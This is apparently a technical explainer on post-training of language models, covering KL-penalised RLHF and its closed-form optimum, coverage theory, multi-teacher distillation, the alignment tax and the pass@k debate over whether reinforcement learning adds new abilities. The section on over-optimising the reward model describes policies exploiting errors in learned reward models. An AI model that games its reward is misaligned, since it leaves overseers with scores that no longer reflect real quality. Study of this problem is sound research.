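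That matters for the institute's Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which repeat the R1-Zero experiment by running reinforcement learning with no supervised stage in between. The researchers say they wanted the midtraining data to support RL-Zero, among other models. A good result from such a run would show that a developer can skip the instruction-tuning stage, but not that a model can do without the kind of data used in it, because this one has already learned from millions of instructions and about 3 million documents of worked reasoning. Because the model is open, anyone can look up what it was trained on.

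DeepSeek describes its own pretraining data in less detail. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and electronic books, and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may have learned from them indirectly. They also credit the mathematical and programming text in its training data for its ability to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning can then select.

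This possibility was one reason for the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data couldn't have included reasoning copied from one. The model's later improvement on AIME makes it unlikely that R1-Zero's long reasoning came entirely from imitating reasoning models. It doesn't rule out help from ordinary worked solutions or earlier chatbots' answers, which were already common on the web.

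The same trend may help explain why Lin and colleagues got good results from prompting alone, since newer pretrained models were probably trained on many more conversations with assistants. Comparisons of models with and without instruction tuning are increasingly comparisons of different amounts of it.

### Several specialists teaching one model

Some developers in 2026 train one model with several teacher models. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation and says Xiaomi introduced it with MiMo-V2-Flash. He lists DeepSeek V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that have adopted it.

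The process begins with supervised fine-tuning of one shared model. Developers then make a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with further supervised fine-tuning on that field followed by reinforcement learning. In the last stage a single student writes its own responses, and the specialists supply the training signal. A common way to do this is to compare the student's probability for each token it wrote, $\pi_S$, with the teacher's, $\pi_T$:

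$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, that token adds about 1.6 to the loss, and training makes it less likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the token subtracts about 1.6, and training makes it more likely.

This signal covers every token, whereas a checker gives one score for a whole response. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from, but the teacher's signal can still show where each answer went wrong. The student is also trained on its own outputs, unlike the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on finished examples.

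Even with a better training signal, a model still needs a competent start. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions for a good response: the model must reach useful partial responses, and then give enough probability to a good next token. Distillation on the student's own samples directly targets the second condition. If the student has started producing a list of quiz questions, the teacher can only give probabilities for continuing that list, and these may mean little on text so unlike the teacher's own. Outside examples can show the model partial responses it would rarely reach by itself, and Zhao and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning among the methods that can do this.

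These recipes therefore use instruction tuning twice, once for the shared model and again for each specialist. Lambert says the specialists are trained with older recipes, so any preference training they receive still starts from a supervised model. The student learns the results of that training from the specialists' probabilities, and may not be trained on human comparisons directly.

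## How the penalty for drift ties the result to the starting model

RLHF usually ties the trained model to its starting model with a KL penalty, so the starting model affects the goal of training as well as the first samples. A short calculation gives the exact model that scores best for a given reward and penalty weight. In that model, the probability of each response depends on its reward and on how likely the starting model was to write it.

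### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, here a frozen copy of the starting model. RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

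The weight $\beta$ sets how much extra reward a given amount of drift has to earn.

The paper that introduced DPO, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), derives the optimum in a few lines. A reward $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1 across responses. Dividing each by their total, $Z(x)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

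$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) also proves.

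In the ideal result, each starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The derivation assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, so a neural network trained for a limited time only approximates this result. DPO has the same tie to the reference model, because its loss comes from solving this formula for the reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^3 \approx 20.1$. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.813 and 0.020, which total 1.533. The best response therefore has a final probability of $0.020/1.533$, or about 1.3%. The table compares this result with those for a better starting model and for a weaker penalty.

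| Starting probabilities | $\beta$ | Probabilities at the optimum | Average reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.299, 0.001 | 1 | 45.7%, 53.0%, 1.3% | 0.30, 0.57 |
| 0.66, 0.29, 0.05 | 1 | 26.9%, 32.1%, 40.9% | 0.44, 1.55 |
| 0.70, 0.299, 0.001 | 0.5 | 21.1%, 66.7%, 12.2% | 0.30, 1.03 |

The two starting models differ by only about five percentage points in the probability they give the best response, a gap that a few demonstrations could easily produce. Ideal training with the same reward and penalty widens the gap to about 40 points. Halving $\beta$ also helps the weaker starting model, but not enough for it to catch up. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best response would get more than 99.99% of the probability whichever model training started from, so the starting model matters at the optimum only when $\beta$ is fairly large compared with the differences in reward.

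### What the optimum allows and what sampling finds

Dividing the formula for one response $a$ by the formula for another response $b$ removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

A response with a starting probability of zero therefore stays at zero, whatever its reward. If its starting probability is small but not zero, a higher reward can make up for it. To become as likely as another response that started out $k$ times as likely, a response needs a reward that is $\beta \ln k$ higher.

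InstructGPT's penalty had a weight of only 0.02. At the optimum, a response is more likely than one that was a billion times as likely under the starting model if its reward is higher by more than $0.02 \times \ln 10^9$, or about 0.41. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 0.41 is a mild preference, with a labeller choosing the higher-reward response about 60% of the time.

PPO can't reach that optimum directly, because it learns from responses it samples. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 256,000 episodes, each one response to one prompt. If every episode had used the same prompt, a response with a probability of one in a billion would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of appearing even once. The episodes actually covered about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight responses for each. With a penalty this weak, sampling limits rare responses much more than the penalty does.

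These calculations make more sense for kinds of response than for exact wordings. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ and is very unlikely to be sampled twice. But many wordings can be equally good. When all the responses in a group have the same reward, the optimum multiplies the group's total probability by the same factor as each member's. Training therefore depends on how much probability the starting model gives to all the good responses together.

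### Learning from similar problems

Sampling limits a model less than these figures suggest, because a success on one problem can raise the probability of similar responses on others. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models, mostly of about 10 million parameters, from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest four times out of five. Sometimes the rule has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer.

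Because the researchers wrote all the training games, they could control how often a model saw a player switch from the key to the hammer after two failures. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty, giving a reward of 1 for escaping the room. When players in the training games had switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When players had switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training also cut the models' already low probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

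Most runs learned to switch tools on all nine test rules or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned from other rules to try the other tool after repeated failures. So a model can learn a response it never sampled, provided that similar responses succeed often enough in other cases.

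Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict success by calculating, before training, how many groups should contain at least one winning switch. The odds of success were even when that number was about 35. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in only 1 of 232 decisions. The puzzles used a tiny artificial vocabulary and an exact reward, so the figure of 35 is unlikely to apply to a large assistant trained on human preferences.

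### Coverage

Coverage is the term for how much probability a starting model gives to the good responses that training is meant to find. It has several formal versions. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the optimum with the reference model:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*) = \sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

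This is the largest factor by which the optimum raises the probability of any response, so a higher number means worse coverage. It is roughly the number of responses someone would need to draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the factor is 13.1 for the weaker starting model and 8.2 for the better one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the weaker model's factor to 122, because the optimum then lies further from the starting model.

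Foster and colleagues separately count the rewards an algorithm requests, which are expensive when people supply them, and the responses it samples from the model. Ordinary online preference training requests a reward for each response it samples, so poor coverage can increase both numbers. An earlier algorithm called XPO adds a bonus for exploration and can work with few rewards even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows whether its training objective can be optimised efficiently.

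Their main theorem shows that exploration can't avoid the cost of sampling. Let $d$ be the number of features that describe a response, and suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1. For any algorithm that requests far fewer rewards than there are possible responses, some problem exists on which it must draw on the order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C_{\text{cov}}(\pi^*)\right\}$$

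samples. The proof hides a single good response. An algorithm can find it by searching through an exponentially large set of possible model weights, or by sampling from the starting model until the response appears.

They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this bound. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model but collects rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already scored. It then estimates the reward of new responses and uses the estimates to accept or reject further samples. Better coverage reduces the number of samples it needs, while the number of rewards it collects stays moderate.

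These results depend on three strong assumptions: the model's internal features stay frozen, its output depends on them through a single layer of adjustable weights, and those weights can produce the ideal result. The lower bound also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular model will fail to learn a particular skill. That worst case involves a single hidden response, which is a poor description of tasks where partial success leads towards full success.

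### Later theory on starting probability

Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, show a more direct dependence on the starting model in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Each prompt in their setting has one correct response, and a checker marks whole responses right or wrong. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, the number of checks needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as

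$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. When $1/\alpha$ dominates, lowering the starting probability from 1% to 0.1% makes training about ten times as expensive. For prompts on which the starting model does hardly better than random tokens, the cost can grow exponentially with the length of the response. A reward that checks the response after every token avoids this, because the model then needs reasonable coverage of the next token rather than of the whole answer. Their model, too, has frozen features.

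Since supervised training produces the starting model, it is also worth knowing what it does to coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a version that depends on a sampling budget $N$:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the source of the training data and $\hat\pi$ is the model trained on it. The value is the share of the data source's responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write than the source is. The paper proves that low values are necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work, where best-of-$N$ draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It also proves that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves the average loss. However, in its experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage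 sometimes got worse even as the model's distance from the data source kept shrinking. The supervised checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best one to start from.

Some direct experimental evidence supports the role of coverage. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports training on a single competition mathematics problem with a sparse reward. An unmodified Qwen 2.5 7B instruction-tuned model stalled at about 10% accuracy, while a version first trained on the correct derivation reached about 85%. This shows that adding one missing solution can make reinforcement learning work on that problem, but not that the model became better at mathematics in general.

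### Over-optimising the reward model

The penalty makes good but rare responses harder to reach, but developers keep it because a model that drifts too far can exploit errors in the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised instruction-tuned GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

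The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model, then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and training beyond that point lowers the gold score. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

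Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. It only made the model settle sooner, which they liken to stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with a moderate penalty, with $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ratings with $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$. The two findings are compatible, because InstructGPT's training had a fixed length and the penalty helped determine how far the model had moved by the end.

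DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

More preference data allows more drift, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain over the reference model can't exceed

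$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further drift can't bring any more true reward, and it risks over-optimisation. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only about a tenth, if $p$ is 1.

Aouad and colleagues tested the shape the formula predicts with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. All the candidate responses came from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. If it also holds for human preferences, collecting more comparisons is an expensive way to get further from the starting model, and improving the starting model looks like the better option.

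### Abilities lost during InstructGPT's training

The penalty also serves to preserve what the starting model could already do, but it did this poorly in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter models on standard language tasks, using few-shot prompts:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
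| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO scored about 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points lower on translation. The supervised baseline also scored somewhat lower than GPT-3, though it wasn't the exact checkpoint PPO started from. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax" because they give developers a reason to prefer a model without the preference training.

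The remedy was to keep pretraining the model during PPO. The researchers added a term to the objective that raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" set $\gamma$, the weight on the added pretraining term, to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every PPO episode. This restored performance on SQuADv2, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered most of the loss on the other two tests. Labellers' preferences for the model's responses changed little. The finished InstructGPT models used this objective, so the closed-form optimum describes only the versions trained without the pretraining term.

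A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for training on pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, and measured drift from the original GPT-3. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty only measures drift on responses to the training prompts, which came from customers. A model can stay close to its reference on those responses and still change on reading tests or translation. Pretraining text covers a much wider range.

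### Resetting the reference model

A fixed reference model can also fail to keep good responses likely during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the starting model writes the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy gradient training can still push that response's probability close to zero before it recovers, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the target gets closer to the maximum reward. This happens even with exact gradients and a penalty for drift from the starting model.

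In the worked example, a rising average reward can hide such a loss. Suppose training without a penalty has brought the probabilities of the three responses to 0.30, 0.699 and 0.001, for an average reward of 0.702. If each response has its own adjustable score inside the model, the gradient for that score is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is $0.699 \times 0.298$, or about 0.208, for the response with reward 1, but only $0.001 \times 2.298$, or about 0.002, for the response with reward 3. After the scores are updated and the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, the response with reward 1 has become more likely and the best response, with reward 3, less likely.

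A weak penalty pulls the model back too late to prevent this, while a strong one keeps it from improving much. Huang and colleagues show that developers can avoid the dilemma by using a strong penalty and repeatedly replacing the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. If every round reaches its optimum, the result after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

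If each round penalizes drift from the previous round's model, the optimum after $t$ rounds equals that of a single round with the penalty weight divided by $t$. In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, the chance of the best response would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% after one round, 12% after two and 55% after three. When each round comes close enough to its optimum, the model keeps at least half its starting chance of writing a best response on most prompts. The full guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO and again assume frozen features.

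Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's training procedures and a method called ProRL also reset the reference. With resets, the penalty limits drift within each round but not the total distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this distance matters for over-optimisation when the reward model is learned.

### Training without a penalty

If a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the formula implies that the odds of a correct answer at the optimum are the starting odds times $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so a model that starts with a 1% success rate would reach 99.6%, and one that starts at one in a million would reach only about 2%. Correct responses also keep the same proportions to one another as in the starting model, because they all have the same reward. Developers of reasoning models who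 drop the penalty give up these ties to the starting model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model could produce. At zero, the objective no longer depends on the starting model. Any model that always answers correctly is then optimal, even if it gives the same solution every time or has become worse at everything the checker doesn't measure. Which of these models training reaches depends on the sampled responses and the path of the updates.

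The starting model still matters because it supplies those first responses. The runs in which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' models abandoned the hammer had no KL penalty, so removing the penalty doesn't help a model learn an answer it almost never generates. PPO's clipping limits each update, but many small updates can add up to a large drift. Developers who drop the penalty when using a learned reward model therefore need another way to control drift, such as DeepSeek's 400-step limit.

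## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the starting model lacks

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does for a model that usually fails at a task. Some think it only raises the probability of good responses the model could already write. Others think it can build new abilities, for example by combining skills the model had only used separately. If the first view is right, the model's abilities come only from its pretraining data and demonstrations, so a developer who wants a more capable model has to improve those.

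Almost all the evidence comes from experiments with automatic checkers and models of up to 32 billion parameters. None of the experiments described here used human preferences. The disagreement is also partly about degree. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no correct answer is strictly new to it. But training might let a model produce, in a practical number of attempts, answers that the starting model would almost never produce.

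### Why researchers count problems solved at least once

Both views predict that average accuracy will rise, so researchers distinguish them by comparing the models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, at large k. The starting model should catch up with the trained one if training only made existing successes more frequent, and should stay behind if training added an ability.

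Suppose a starting model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and the other two 0.01% of the time. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, but pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to about 80%. The trained model is much more useful for a single attempt, but it now rarely solves two problems that the starting model could almost always solve within 256 attempts.

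To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw $n$ responses to a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number that are correct, $c$. The estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one correct answer.

### Evidence that the starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison across mathematics, coding and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared pretrained Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning, most of which the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained using GRPO. For coding and images, they started from models that already had instruction tuning or similar training, because reinforcement learning directly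 from a pretrained model had been unstable and less effective for those tasks.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, another trained model solved one problem that its starting model had missed but failed on four that its starting model had solved.

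Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level collection Omni-MATH, and followed it as training continued:

| GRPO steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
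| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The loss at large k was small at first and grew with training. It wasn't inevitable, since three of the six algorithms compared (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished slightly above the starting model on the new problems. MATH500, a set of competition problems, is a poor test at this k because the starting model already solved 96% of it.

Imitating a stronger model had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by R1, and that version had a much higher pass@k than the starting model at every k tested. So a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to solve more of these problems, but reinforcement learning on the same starting model hadn't taught it to.

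Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in their starting models. Their direct evidence for this comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 responses to each from the trained model. The starting model gave those responses a fairly high probability, which fits their conclusion but can't establish it for every problem.

### Lucky answers and the choice of k

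A model given many attempts can get a problem right by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and at least once in 8,192 attempts 99.97% of the time. Allowing many attempts therefore favors a model that spreads its guesses widely over one that keeps returning to the same wrong answer.

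Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers to the hardest problems rested on sound reasoning by reading the solutions. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K grade-school problems that the starting model answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figure was 5 of 6, with one more too ambiguous to count. These results are reassuring, but the check covered few problems and may have been lenient. In one solution they present as correct reasoning, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right.

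Coding results showed the same crossing, and they are harder to dismiss because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But no value of k settles whether a model has an ability. The trained model looks far more capable at k = 1, and every model would solve every problem given unlimited attempts. If a model needs 1,000 attempts to solve a problem, it can do so in practice only for a user who can make that many attempts and has a checker to pick out the one success.

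### Longer training and ProRL

One reply is that these experiments were too short and too narrow. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA proposed ProRL, a method for much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, and said that it expands what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind that used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took about 16,000 GPU hours. The researchers used rule-based checks to assign rewards and periodically reset the reference model.

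The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on R1's solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 by an average of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers in the wrong markers and so failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. In the harder categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest that more fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning might help.

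They didn't compare the models at large k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, did so for ProRL and several other models, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question. Instead of comparing only averages, they counted which questions each model solved at least once:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
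| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, then nearly half the time, only one of two sets of 8,192 responses would include a correct answer. Chance should produce gains and losses about equally often, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses, though it could explain 16 against 23. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, which makes an unfavourable result somewhat more credible.

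Their AIME figures show that scores at a very large k can reveal little about a model's ability. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%, but random guessing would have beaten both. ProRL's answers had also become more concentrated, so the starting model may have been ahead partly because it guessed more widely.

ProRL's strongest results are on puzzles. On a difficult graph-colouring task, it succeeded 96% of the time in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, which needed up to 2,048 attempts to match it. On three other puzzle types, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. Long training evidently can enable a small model to solve new problems on some tasks, but in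 this case the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, the GRPO variant. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt but trailed by 55.1% to 66.9% with 256. Supervised training, however, also shows the model worked solutions.

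### Controlling what the model has already seen

A skill that looks new after reinforcement learning may already have been in the pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of operations it needed. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

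In the first experiment, the pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. On problems like those in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model solved only occasionally, did raise pass@128. It did so even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the starting model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points.

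This is good evidence that reinforcement learning did extend the model's abilities, though in a limited way. The model could already perform the individual operations and learned to string more of them together. As in Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle experiments, success on easier problems carried over to problems the model had almost never solved.

The second experiment varied the setting of the word problems, such as a zoo or a school. During pretraining, the models saw one setting at every level of difficulty but the other only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning on both settings failed to transfer the harder skills to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning therefore needed some simple material from the second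 setting to build on, but a small amount was enough.

Midtraining also helped. The researchers kept total computation fixed and replaced part of the reinforcement learning with next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations. This mixture beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best results on those problems, while using a smaller share gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations.

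Zhang and colleagues argue that the two views don't conflict. Studies that find no new ability mostly test subjects that pretraining covered well, while studies that find new abilities test subjects where the model could still improve. Zhang's models did only arithmetic, so the 1% threshold may not apply to a large general model, but the explanation fits most of the other results.

### Choosing a strategy and improving it

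In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled the demonstrations instead of the pretraining data. They tested whether reinforcement learning could produce a new method for solving a problem or only select among the methods in the demonstrations. They used an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and an arithmetic system of 11 numbers with scrambled names, so that ordinary mathematical knowledge would be of little direct use.

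Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A solution could work forwards through the operations, which is the natural method for the first type, or backwards from the end, which is natural for the second. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, all on problems of 2 to 5 steps. They then ran GRPO on problems of 6 to 9 steps, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems.

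| Solutions in the demonstrations | Find the result, before and after GRPO | Find the starting number, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1%, 99.3% | 10.7%, 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9%, 11.6% | 38.9%, 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3%, 97.1% | 27.1%, 94.1% |

The model that had seen both methods at first picked one more or less at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it was matching the method to the problem, which produced most of its improvement. The models that had seen only one method never learned the other. On the type of problem that didn't suit their method, they stayed near 9%, the score expected from guessing among 11 numbers. Guessing would still have put a correct answer in about half of their groups of eight answers, so they failed more because they lacked good reasoning to reinforce than because they lacked rewards.

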